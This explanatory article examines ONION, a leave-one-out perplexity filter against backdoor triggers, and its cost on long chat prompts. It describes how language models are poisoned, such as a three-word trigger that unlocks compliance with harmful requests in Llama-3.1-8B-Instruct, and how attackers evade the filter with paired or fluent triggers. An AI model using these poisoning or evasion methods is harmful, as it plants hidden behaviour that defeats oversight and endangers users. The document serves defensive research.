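# Leave-one-out outlier-word filters on long chat prompts

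## How does deleting one word at a time expose a backdoor trigger?

A leave-one-out outlier-word filter defends a language model by removing words that look as if somebody slipped them into a text before the model reads it. The filter deletes one word, checks whether the rest of the text has become more fluent, puts the word back and moves on to the next. It removes the words whose deletion makes the text much more fluent.

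Leave-one-out filters are meant to stop backdoors from activating. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other property of the text that the attacker chose in advance. The standard filter of this kind comes from *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which tested it on sentences from film reviews, Twitter and news articles. Chat models now take in thousands of words at a time, and it is not clear that a method built for one sentence still works at that length.

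### A backdoor in a chat model

A small set of training examples can plant a backdoor in a chat model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. Most of the examples in a typical training set were ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and some were harmful requests followed by a refusal. The rest were harmful requests that ended in the words "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", followed by answers that did what the request asked.

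In one run, 100 of the 1,000 training examples contained the three-word trigger. The model then complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. When a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, the model still behaved normally 93% of the time. Someone who tests the model without knowing the trigger will therefore see almost nothing wrong, and trying odd words at random is unlikely to help much. A large amount of clean data doesn't protect against the attack either. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even as they raised the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

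An attacker can also poison the much larger body of web text that a model trains on first. In this part of the study, the trigger was the string SUDO in angle brackets, which made the model produce gibberish. According to Anthropic's account, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a normal document, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen fragments of text. At every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 such documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These were raw models, though, and Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors did not survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the study's fine-tuning attack is the one relevant to chat.

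Hardly anybody writes either trigger in a normal request. A word filter that measures how badly each word fits its surroundings therefore has a chance of catching one like "Astrumando" without a list of known triggers.

### Putting a number on fluency

The filter measures the prompt with a second language model. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare string may break up into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Chat programs use these probabilities to generate replies, but the filter uses them only to check how well the model predicted the existing text.

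The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it given the preceding text, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1/100,000 has a surprisal of 11.5 nats.

Perplexity condenses the surprisals of a whole text into one number: the exponential of the average surprisal per token. The formula in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of documentation for a widely used software library, amounts to this for a text *X* of *N* tokens:

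$$\text{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\right), \qquad s_i = -\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the surprisal of token $x_i$. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/20, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.00. The average is 1.84 and the perplexity is 6.3, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens at every step. If the last token is replaced with a rare string that has a probability of 1/100,000, the average rises to 3.97 and the perplexity to 53, although the other three tokens are unchanged.

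Lower perplexity means more fluent text, in the narrow sense that the model predicts it better. Perplexity suits models that work from left to right, but Hugging Face warns that it is not clearly defined for models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Qi and colleagues chose GPT-2, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model over a text, gives the surprisal of every token and therefore the perplexity.

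### The algorithm, step by step

ONION involves two models. The served model answers the user and may have a backdoor. The scoring model, usually a small one, only measures perplexity. For an input of *n* words, Qi and colleagues' procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the scoring model over the full text and record the perplexity, $p_0$.
2. Remove word *i*, run the scoring model over the remaining text and record the new perplexity, $p_i$. Put the word back and do the same for the next word, until every word has had its turn.
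3. Compute a suspicion score for each word, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. A large positive score means that the text became much more fluent without the word.
4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, and pass what is left to the served model.

The whole procedure takes *n* + 1 forward passes of the scoring model, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

Qi and colleagues use the example sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is a trigger from earlier attacks. They give no scores for it, so the numbers here are illustrative, and each word counts as one token for simplicity. The surprisals, in order, are 3.0, 4.0, 2.5, 12.0, 5.0, 7.0 and 1.5 nats. They add up to 35 and average 5, so the perplexity $p_0$ is 148.

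Take away "cf" and two things happen. Its own 12 nats disappear from the sum, which by itself would bring the perplexity down to 46. The words after it also become easier to predict, because "this" now follows "love" and not a meaningless pair of letters. Say that "this" drops from 5.0 to 3.0 nats and "3D" from 7.0 to 6.0. The six remaining words then total 20 nats, the perplexity is 28, and "cf" gets a suspicion score of 120. The other six deletions turn out very differently:

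| Word removed | Total surprisal of the other six words (nats) | Perplexity without the word | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 36.0 | 403 | −255 |
| really | 32.5 | 225 | −77 |
| love | 34.0 | 289 | −141 |
| cf | 20.0 | 28 | 120 |
| this | 32.0 | 207 | −59 |
| 3D | 30.5 | 161 | −13 |
| movie | 33.5 | 266 | −118 |

Some scores are negative, even though removing a word like "really" hardly harms the sentence, because "cf" is still there. Without an easily predicted word, the 12 nats of "cf" count for more in an average over six words than they did over seven. "Movie" is the clearest example. Removing it changes no other surprisal, because nothing follows it, but the average rises from 5 to 5.58 because its surprisal was below average. Removing "3D" takes out an above-average surprisal of 7 nats but makes "movie" harder to predict, and the two effects nearly cancel.

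Real scores can be similar in size. In one film review from the experiments, the trigger "mn" in the phrase "a society mn in transition" had a suspicion score of 148.78.

The threshold is the only setting the user has to choose. Lowering it catches more triggers but also deletes more harmless words. Qi and colleagues recommend tuning it on normal text, making it as small as possible while the served model still does its job well. Without any normal text to tune on, they set it to 0, so the filter removes every word whose absence makes the text even slightly more fluent. In the table above, thresholds of 0 and 100 would both remove "cf" and keep the other words.

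The filter scores each word by deleting it alone from the complete text, so it never tests the effect of deleting two words together. With a trigger such as "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", deleting any one of the three strange words leaves the other two in place. Each of the three can still earn a positive score, because removing a word with far above-average surprisal usually lowers the average even if other such words remain. Qi and colleagues also tried two search algorithms that look for the best combination of words to delete, but they report that neither performed better overall than the simple procedure and both took longer.

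### Requirements and assumptions

The first three steps use only the input text and a scoring model, not the served model. A company that rents a chat model over the internet can therefore run the filter as well as the developer can, without seeing the model's parameters or training data. This was a large part of the filter's appeal in 2020. The one earlier defence for text that Qi and colleagues knew of, BKI, searches the training data for suspicious keywords, so it is useless to somebody who downloads a finished model. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) list ONION as a black-box defence for use after training. They point out that defences at this stage require neither access to the training process nor prior knowledge of the attacker and the trigger.

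The filter doesn't need to know the trigger in advance because it scores "cf", "mn" and "Astrumando" by the same rule, the change in perplexity when the word is deleted. It also doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. Gibberish, compliance with a harmful request and a wrong verdict on a film review all depend on a trigger in the input, so the backdoor should not activate once the trigger is removed. However, the filter doesn't establish that the served model has a backdoor, because it detects any words that fit badly, regardless of who put them there or why.

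The filter works only if the trigger is an inserted word that breaks the fluency of the text around it. Qi and colleagues took this assumption from the attacks of their day, almost all of which inserted a word or sentence unrelated to its context. Deleting an inserted trigger restores the original text, but if an attacker had replaced a word instead, deletion would leave the sentence missing a word. Because the trigger breaks fluency, the scoring model gives it a low probability. This also depends on the scoring model, since a string common in its training data would not stand out. Some later attacks use a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, so there may be no single odd word to find.

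### What a chat prompt contains

The original experiments used short inputs, typically a self-contained sentence of film criticism written by one person in ordinary prose. A chat prompt is all the text the model receives before its next reply, and the user's latest message may be a small part of it.

A chat prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and general instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the software silently puts this before the user's text, with special markers that show where one ends and the other begins. In a longer conversation, the user's earlier messages and the model's replies follow. The prompt may also contain worked examples of the task, such as the multiple-choice computer science questions that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, which include lettered options and Python expressions.

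Prompts can also include material from elsewhere. Users paste in contracts, articles and spreadsheets, programmers add source code, and a search system may add web pages that the user has never opened. A model that works as an agent calls other programs and gets their output back as text, such as search results, database records and error messages. Somebody who asks why a program keeps crashing might type a single line, while the full prompt holds a page of instructions, several earlier exchanges, a few hundred lines of code and a log full of timestamps and memory addresses. Jurafsky and Martin say modern language models can take in tens of thousands of tokens, and some prompts use much of that capacity.

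A trigger can appear in any of these parts. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, it came straight after the user's request. Anthropic also raises the possibility that attackers could embed triggers in websites, making a model unusable when it retrieves a page from them. The user has not typed such a trigger and may never see it. A filter that scored only the user's latest message would miss it, so the filter has to cover the retrieved page too.

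## How well does the filter work on the short texts it was built for?

Qi and colleagues first released their results in 2020 and published them at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2021, before chat models were in wide use. The served models were BERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network. Both were classifiers, which label text rather than generate it. GPT-2 was the scoring model throughout.

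The texts came from three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative. OffensEval contains offensive and inoffensive tweets, and AG News contains news items on four topics. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of a different kind of trigger, gives average lengths of 19, 25 and 38 words respectively.

Qi and colleagues tested five attacks. Three insert words at random places. One of these uses rare strings such as "cf" and "mn", another uses words of medium frequency, and the third uses common words. The fourth attack, RIPPLES, also inserts rare strings, but it is designed so that the backdoor survives further training on clean data. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) had introduced RIPPLES a few months earlier. The fifth attack inserts the same whole sentence every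 time.

Two numbers measure the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing texts that get the label the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on texts without a trigger. Averaged over all the experiments, the filter lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by 0.99 points. These are three of the results for BERT, tested straight after the poisoning:

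| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success before and after filtering (%) | Clean accuracy before and after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | One rare word | 100 → 38.05 | 90.88 → 89.95 |
| SST-2 | One fixed sentence | 100 → 75.60 | 90.33 → 88.48 |
| AG News | Five rare words | 100 → 52.29 | 93.97 → 93.53 |

The filter was cheap in accuracy, then, but a large share of the attacks still worked.

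### One word decides the outcome

Qi and colleagues looked more closely at the first row of the table, where each of 912 film-review sentences contained one rare trigger word. The filter removed 75.66% of the trigger words (its recall), but it also removed an average of 0.57 harmless words per sentence. Of the words it removed, 56.19% were triggers (its precision). In a review containing the phrase "frowns on mn more than a few faces", for example, it deleted both the trigger "mn" and the harmless word "screen".

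The attack succeeded in all 222 sentences where the filter left the trigger in, however many other words it removed. A trigger that scores just below the threshold is therefore as effective as one that scores far below it. In the 690 sentences where the filter removed the trigger, the attack success rate was 18.12%. With a recall of 76%, attack success could not have fallen below 24%, even if the classifier had handled every other sentence correctly.

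The 18% could reflect ordinary classifier errors rather than an active backdoor. The measure counts any negative review that the classifier labels positive, and the classifier mislabels some even without a trigger. Deleting harmless words may cause more of these errors. Attack success was about 15% when the filter removed the trigger and at most one harmless word, but 33% in the 42 sentences that lost the trigger and four or more harmless words. Qi and colleagues conclude that mistaken deletions have little effect, which seems right for one lost word but less certain for several.

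The filter deleted an average of 0.63 words, or about one in thirty, from sentences without a trigger, and left 71% of them unchanged. Most of the deleted words were rare. The classifier was right on 90% of the unchanged sentences and 82% of the altered ones, though some of the altered ones may have been hard to classify anyway. The published accuracies for the separate groups of sentences average 87.8%, not the 89.95% reported for the whole test set, so the loss in accuracy may have been closer to three points than one. Even a small loss per sentence could matter more in a prompt of several thousand words.

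### Choosing the threshold

Qi and colleagues tuned the threshold by checking how accurately the classifier labelled filtered texts from a validation set, which holds clean, labelled texts kept apart from the training data. On SST-2, lowering the threshold made every attack less successful and hardly changed accuracy on clean texts.

A later paper, *MSDT* (Roh, Cheng and Fang, 2022), also set the threshold to 0. It reported that the filter cut the success rate of rare-word attacks on SST-2 by 84.4 points, compared with 62 in the original experiment. Clean accuracy fell by 1.93 points, about twice as much as before. The filter could also badly damage the text. In "i do n't have an i tq am sam clue", a joke about the film *I Am Sam*, it deleted "i", "am", "sam", "clue" and the full stop along with the trigger "tq".

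A lower threshold can also help the attacker. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) set the threshold by the share of clean texts that the classifier got right before filtering but wrong afterwards. On Yelp reviews with one rare trigger word, 40% of attacks got through when that share was about 0.5%. Lowering the threshold until the share reached 1% cut this to 3.5%, but lowering it further, to a share of 5%, raised it to 12%. Yang and colleagues explain that a very low threshold starts to remove the words that express the reviewer's opinion. A bad review without its negative words may then get the positive label the attacker wanted.

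The best threshold therefore has to be found for each kind of text. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) used the fallback value of 0 when it tested ONION for comparison.

### Trigger sentences and pairs of words

A trigger sentence is harder to remove than a single odd word. In a sentence like "I watched this 3D movie", each word is easy to predict from the ones before it, and deleting any one of them leaves a gap. On SST-2, the filter lowered the sentence attack's success rate by 22 to 34 points, depending on the classifier, compared with 37 to 62 points for the rare-word attack.

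Yang and colleagues attacked with longer, more natural sentences, such as a remark about having seen the film with friends at a nearby cinema. With the filter's threshold set to spoil about 1% of clean texts, 94% to 100% of these attacks got past it on five datasets.

The trigger sentence has to suit the text, though. On AG News with BERT, the filter did better against the trigger sentence than against rare words, with falls of 63 and 48 points respectively. *Hidden Killer*, which has the same figures for this attack, gives the sentence as "no cross, no crown", a proverb that would look odd in most news reports.

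Qi and colleagues also tried the filter on poisoned training data, to stop the classifier from learning the backdoor. With BERT, this lowered the success rate of the rare-word attack by 87 points but lowered the sentence attack's by only 3. The filter deleted parts of the trigger sentence, and BERT learned to treat the remaining words as the trigger.

*Hidden Killer* uses a sentence structure as its trigger instead of inserted words. It rewords a review to begin with a subordinate clause, as in "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Filtering lowered the attack success rate against BERT on SST-2 only from 98.18% to 98.02%.

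Even rare words can get past the filter if two appear side by side. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested ONION on three classification tasks with a threshold of 10. When each text contained one trigger word, the filter removed it and the classifier's accuracy returned to normal. When they put two trigger words together, the filter removed only one of them in most texts, and the other still activated the backdoor.

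Chen and colleagues explain that the second trigger keeps the perplexity high after the first is removed. That can't be the whole reason, as the earlier example "I really love cf this 3D movie" shows. Its illustrative surprisals added up to 35 nats, its perplexity was 148 and "cf" scored 120. We can extend the example by inserting "mn" after "cf" and leaving the surprisals of the other words unchanged.

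- If "mn" also has a surprisal of 12 nats, the eight words total 47 nats and the perplexity is 356. Deleting either trigger brings it back to 148. Both words get a score of 208, so the pair is easier to catch than "cf" alone.
- A second meaningless string may be much less surprising straight after a first one. If "mn" has a surprisal of only 5 nats there, the total is 40 nats and the perplexity is 148. Deleting "mn" leaves the perplexity at 148. Deleting "cf" puts "mn" straight after "love", where its surprisal rises to 12 nats, and the perplexity is again 148. Both words get a score of 0, although deleting the two together would bring the perplexity down to 28.

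Two triggers can thus hide each other when one makes the other easier to predict, which is more likely when they are neighbours.

Attackers have often exploited these weaknesses. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and found that attackers tested against ONION more often than any other defence. Nearly all the attacks remained effective, and they evaded the filter mainly by using several trigger words, fluent trigger phrases, or triggers based on sentence structure or style. The attackers knew about ONION, so the review is better evidence of how easily an informed attacker can evade the filter than of how well it works against a careless one.

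### Deleting several words at once

One way to handle paired triggers is to test deleting several words at once. Qi and colleagues tried two search algorithms for this, both of which start with 60 versions of a text, each missing different words. Particle swarm optimisation moves all the versions towards the most fluent ones found so far. A genetic algorithm joins parts of two fluent versions and then deletes one more word. Each search ran for up to 20 rounds.

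With BERT and rare trigger words, the results were as follows:

| Method | SST-2, one trigger: fall in attack success (points) | SST-2: fall in clean accuracy (points) | AG News, five triggers: fall in attack success (points) | AG News: fall in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 61.95 | 0.93 | 47.71 | 0.44 |
| Particle swarm | 62.25 | 2.26 | 27.76 | 1.59 |
| Genetic algorithm | 81.94 | 6.61 | 78.93 | 1.67 |

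The particle swarm gained almost nothing on SST-2 and did worse on AG News. The genetic algorithm stopped many more attacks, but it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by nearly seven points.

Qi and colleagues concluded that neither search was better overall, which is slightly unfair to the genetic algorithm. On AG News, it stopped far more attacks while losing about one more point of accuracy. Each of those texts had five triggers, which is when testing sets of words should help most. Their objection to the algorithm's running time is stronger. It can produce up to 1,200 candidates for one text (60 versions in each of 20 rounds), while deleting one word at a time takes about 20 forward passes for an average SST-2 sentence. The number of possible sets also doubles with every word added to the text.

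### Longer texts got more triggers

The filter reduced attack success by an average of 44 points on SST-2, 60 on OffensEval and 65 on AG News across the attacks and classifiers in the original experiments. It seems to improve as texts get longer, but the longer texts also had more triggers. The word-based attacks inserted one trigger word into each SST-2 sentence, three into each OffensEval tweet and five into each AG News item, although an average AG News text is only about twice as long as an SST-2 sentence.

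Qi and colleagues took this practice from Kurita and colleagues, who inserted 1, 3 and 30 trigger words into texts of about 11, 32 and 328 words, respectively. One reason is that a single trigger may not work reliably in a long text. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that its backdoors were weaker on long film reviews and emails, but about as strong as on SST-2 when a trigger was inserted every ten words.

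Extra triggers give the filter more odd words to find, but they also give the attacker more chances for one to survive. The three datasets also differ in subject matter and number of labels. The original experiments therefore can't isolate the effect of length.

The tests by Yang and colleagues come closer, because every text contained exactly one trigger. These are their results for a rare word, with the threshold set separately for each dataset to spoil about 1% of clean texts:

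| Dataset | Average length (words) | Attacks that got through (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 17 | 52.2 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 64 | 27.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 78 | 4.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 135 | 3.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 229 | 7.7 |

The filter did worst on the shortest texts, but their length probably wasn't the cause. On Twitter and Jigsaw, the attacker wanted offensive posts to pass as inoffensive. Yang and colleagues point out that offensive words are often rare, so the filter deletes them along with the trigger, and the classifier then labels the remaining text inoffensive. This problem is smaller in the three sets of reviews, where the filter's performance shows no clear trend with length. With a threshold tuned on similar clean text, the filter could still find a single rare word in a review of about 230 words.

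## How fast does the computing cost grow with the length of the prompt?

The longest texts in those tests were film reviews of about 230 words, and the filter ran the scoring model about 230 times for each one. A prompt of 10,000 words needs 10,001 runs, and each run takes more computation because it covers more text. The total computation therefore grows at least with the square of the prompt's length.

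### Counting the operations

Take a text of *n* words and assume that each word is one token. The first forward pass covers all *n* tokens. Each of the *n* deletions then needs a pass over the remaining *n* − 1 tokens, so the number of tokens the scoring model has to process is:

$$n + n(n-1) = n^2$$

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles both the number of passes and the length of each pass, so the total work quadruples.

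By a common rule of thumb, a model with *P* parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs about 2*P* arithmetic operations to process one token, because it uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. The filter's total is then about 2*Pn*² operations.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with *n*² in a single pass and with *n*³ over *n* passes.

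The smallest version of GPT-2, for example, has about 124 million parameters, although *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which used it to run ONION, gives an older count of 117 million. It has 12 layers, each of which represents a token as 768 numbers. Attention takes about 4 × 768 operations per layer for each pair of tokens, and a token has *n*/2 others before it on average. That comes to about 18,400*n*² operations per pass, or 18,400*n*³ for the whole filter.

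| Words in the text | Tokens processed | Operations before attention | Operations for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A 10,000-word prompt is 500 times as long as a 20-word sentence, but filtering it takes 250,000 times as much computation, even without counting attention. Attention adds little for a single sentence, but it exceeds the rest of the computation at about 13,500 words and makes up most of the total at 100,000 words.

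### When the filter costs more than the chat model

The served model has to read the prompt anyway, so its own reading is a natural yardstick for the filter's cost. A served model with 70 billion parameters needs about 565 times as many operations per token as the scoring model. One scoring pass therefore costs 1/565 as much as the served model's reading of the same prompt, and the filter becomes the more expensive of the two once it needs more than about 565 passes. Leaving attention aside, the condition is:

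$$2P_{\text{scoring}}\,n^2 > 2P_{\text{served}}\,n \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{P_{\text{served}}}{P_{\text{scoring}}} = \frac{70 \text{ billion}}{124 \text{ million}} \approx 565$$

The filter adds about 4% to the computation needed to read a 20-word sentence. For 1,000 words, it takes 1.8 times as much computation as the reading itself, for 10,000 words 18 times, and for 100,000 words 177 times.

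The break-even point depends only on the ratio between the two models' sizes. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the served model, it falls to about 65 words. If a chat model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward its size. A model that uses 20 billion parameters per token has a break-even point of about 160 words.

The calculation simplifies several things:

- **Tokens per word.** Ordinary English averages about 1.3 tokens per word, which raises the filter's cost before attention by 30%. It raises the served model's cost by the same proportion, so the break-even point stays at 565 words. Code and logs can have far more tokens per word. Software that deletes one token at a time, instead of one word, also needs more passes.
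- **The answer.** The served model also has to write a reply, and each token of it costs about as much as a token of the prompt. Counting a 500-word answer moves the break-even point to about 880 words.
- **Attention.** At 565 words, attention adds only about 4% to the filter's work, so it hardly changes the result.
- **Hardware.** A small model working on a short text leaves much of a modern chip idle. The same number of operations can therefore take longer on the scoring model than on the served model.
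- **Repeated work.** The calculation assumes that every pass starts from scratch. Prefix caching, which stores the model's computations for the start of a text, can avoid some of this repetition.

None of these alters the basic pattern. The served model's compute per word stays roughly constant at moderate lengths, while the filter's compute per word keeps rising.

### Total work and waiting time

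No pass depends on the result of another, so the software can run them in parallel to shorten the user's wait. It can create all the shortened versions of the prompt at once, then process as many together on one graphics processor (GPU) as memory allows, or spread them over several GPUs.

Filtering a 10,000-word prompt takes 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, including those for attention. A GPU performing 100 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the rated peak of an Nvidia A100, would take a little over seven minutes. A hundred such GPUs could do it in about four seconds.

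Using a hundred GPUs instead of one shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the filter costs about 24 cents per prompt, while processing the same prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than a cent. Filtering a 100,000-word prompt would take 58 GPU-hours and cost about $116. Even with a hundred GPUs, it would take 35 minutes.

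The served model can't start on the filtered prompt until the filter has decided which words to delete, so the filter delays the first word of the answer. Showing the answer as the model writes it, which can normally hide some of a chat program's slowness, doesn't hide this delay.

Tuning the threshold requires extra computation before the filter goes into use. Yang and colleagues consider this computation small because the validation set is small, which is reasonable for short reviews. But scoring 1,000 clean prompts of 10,000 words each would take about 120 GPU-hours. The user has to score the prompts only once, because the suspicion scores don't depend on the threshold. The served model still has to answer the filtered prompts again for each threshold the user tries.

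### GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens

GPT-2 can't process the last two texts in the table. Its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words of ordinary English. The limit exists because GPT-2 learned a separate set of numbers for each position in a text and has none for positions after the 1,024th. The figures for 10,000 and 100,000 words are for a hypothetical model the same size as GPT-2 but with a longer context window.

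The easiest way to handle a prompt over this limit is to cut off the text after 1,024 tokens. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of words, because no pass covers more than 1,024 tokens. However, the filter can't find a trigger beyond the cut, since deleting a word there leaves the scored text unchanged. The word gets a suspicion score of exactly 0 and stays in the prompt at any threshold of 0 or above.

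Cutting a chat prompt short leaves a serious gap in what the filter checks. The attack by Souly and colleagues places the trigger after the user's request. If the prompt opens with long instructions and a pasted document, that trigger may come thousands of tokens after the cut.

Truncating the text can also distort the scores of the words that remain. If the software truncates after each deletion, removing an early word brings in another token from beyond the length limit. The perplexities before and after the deletion then cover slightly different text, so part of the difference between them is unrelated to the deleted word.

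Another solution is to split the prompt into windows and score each one separately, which changes both the amount of computation and the scores. The user can also choose a scoring model with a longer context window, but such a model is often larger than GPT-2. A scoring model with one billion parameters needs about eight times as much computation per token as GPT-2. The prompt length at which the filter uses as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter served model then drops from 565 words to 70.

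### Measured running times

Researchers have timed the filter mostly on short texts, often to show that their own defence is faster. Yang and colleagues counted passes through the model instead. By their count, ONION needs *l* + 1 perplexity calculations for a text of length *l*, each taking about as much computation as one prediction by the BERT classifier they were protecting. Their own defence, RAP, needs two predictions at any length, because it adds a specially prepared word to the text and checks how much the classifier's output changes. Their count for ONION grows only in proportion to the length because it leaves out the extra computation each pass takes on a longer text.

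*BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) reports speeds measured on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 8000 GPU. With ONION, processing took about half a second per SST-2 sentence (2.1 a second) and 20 seconds per IMDb review (0.05 a second). Without it, BERT classified 160 sentences or 68 reviews a second.

An IMDb review is about 12 times as long as an SST-2 sentence, and filtering it took 42 times as long. The time ratio would be about 12 if every pass took the same time regardless of text length, and about 144 if the time per pass grew in proportion to length. The measured 42 lies between these, which makes sense if each pass has a fixed overhead that matters less as texts get longer.

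The result for Yelp reviews fits less well. ONION processed 1.7 reviews a second, almost as fast as it processed SST-2 examples, although the Yelp reviews used by Yang and colleagues averaged 135 words. Li, Mekala and colleagues don't give the average length of the Yelp reviews they used.

The 20 seconds per review also partly reflect inefficient use of the hardware. If the scoring model was the smallest GPT-2, a 230-word review would need about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations, not counting attention. A GPU performing 100 trillion operations a second would finish these in 0.13 seconds. Better software could make the filter much faster on texts of this length, but the number of operations would still grow with the square of the length.

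In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) timed ONION on four datasets with an Nvidia A40 GPU. OLID is a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language. The last column gives the time divided by the average number of passes.

| Dataset | Average length (words) | Time per text (seconds) | Time per pass (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
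| SST-2 | 19.2 | 0.99 | 49 |
| OLID | 25.1 | 1.26 | 48 |
| AG News | 32.2 | 1.86 | 56 |
| IMDB | 228.3 | 1.98 | 9 |

On the three sets of short texts, each pass took about 50 milliseconds, so the total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of words. At that rate, an IMDB review should have taken more than 11 seconds, but it took less than two. Li, Wu and colleagues say that ONION's running time grows in proportion to the input's length, but they don't explain why IMDB doesn't fit. The software may have processed several versions of a review at once, or shortened the reviews first. GPT-2's 1,024-token limit can't be the main reason, because the average review is far shorter.

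The times in the two studies also conflict. The A40 run took twice as long as the Quadro run on SST-2, but only a tenth as long on IMDB. Differences in software probably matter more than differences between the chips, so neither set of times is a good basis for predicting how long a much longer prompt would take. Extrapolating from the 20-second review to 10,000 words gives a range from 15 minutes, if time grows in proportion to length, to more than 10 hours, if it grows with the square of the length.

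A more recent test also used short sentences. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, ran ONION on SST-2 with one A100 GPU. It took 121 to 124 seconds in total, compared with 27 to 28 seconds for RAP. They don't say how many sentences this covered. If it was one run through the 1,821 sentences of the test set, ONION took about 0.07 seconds per sentence. They call ONION "lightweight", which is fair for sentences of about 19 words.

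Only one of these timings involves a chat model. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and limited its answers to 50 tokens. They don't name the GPU. An answer took 5.42 seconds on average without a defence and 10.94 seconds with ONION. ONION also needed an extra 1,332 megabytes of GPU memory, about 4% of what the chat model used alone.

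Most of the extra time may come from running the chat model a second time, rather than from the ONION filter itself. To decide whether an input contained a trigger, Wang and colleagues gave the chat model the filtered text and checked whether its answer had changed from malicious to harmless. This requires one answer to the original question and another to the filtered one. Two answers would take 10.84 seconds, which leaves only 0.1 seconds for the filter on these short questions.

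Wang and colleagues attribute the delays of the slower defences partly to extra runs of the chat model, but they don't break down the total. The split is less clear still because a simpler method, which measures the perplexity of the whole question once without deleting any words, raised the average time to 7.33 seconds, far more than a single GPT-2 pass over a short question should take. In normal use, ONION would filter the prompt first and the chat model would answer only once. The doubling is therefore a poor estimate of the delay a user would notice, and it doesn't show how the delay would grow with a longer prompt.

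### From short questions to full context windows

A short question takes little computation to filter, but chat prompts quickly become longer. In the earlier example of the crashing program, the instructions might take up 500 words, the earlier exchanges 1,500, the code 3,000 and the log 2,000. Filtering this prompt of about 7,000 words takes about 12 times as much computation as having a 70-billion-parameter model read it.

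Context windows allow much longer prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, can read about 128,000 tokens at once, and in the same year Google described its Gemini 1.5 models as handling millions. The table shows how the filter's cost compares with a 70-billion-parameter model's reading at these lengths. It again assumes one token per word, leaves out attention and uses an imaginary scoring model the size of GPT-2:

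| Prompt | Length (words) | Filter's cost relative to the served model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 20 | 0.04 |
| Question with code and a log | 7,000 | 12 |
| Full context window of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128,000 | 227 |
| One million words | 1,000,000 | 1,770 |

Conversations increase the amount of computation because the software resends the earlier messages to the model with every new one. Suppose a conversation has 20 exchanges of 500 words each. The last prompt is 10,000 words long, and filtering it means processing 100 million tokens. If the filter checks every prompt in full, it processes about 718 million tokens over the whole conversation, seven times as many as for the last prompt alone.

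The served model can avoid most of this repetition by storing its computations for the earlier messages. It then reads only about 10,000 tokens in total, apart from any text the filter has changed. Over the whole conversation, the filter would use about 127 times as much computing as the reading. The problem is larger for agents, which may call other programs dozens of times during one task.

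## Why does one trigger word barely change the perplexity of a long prompt?

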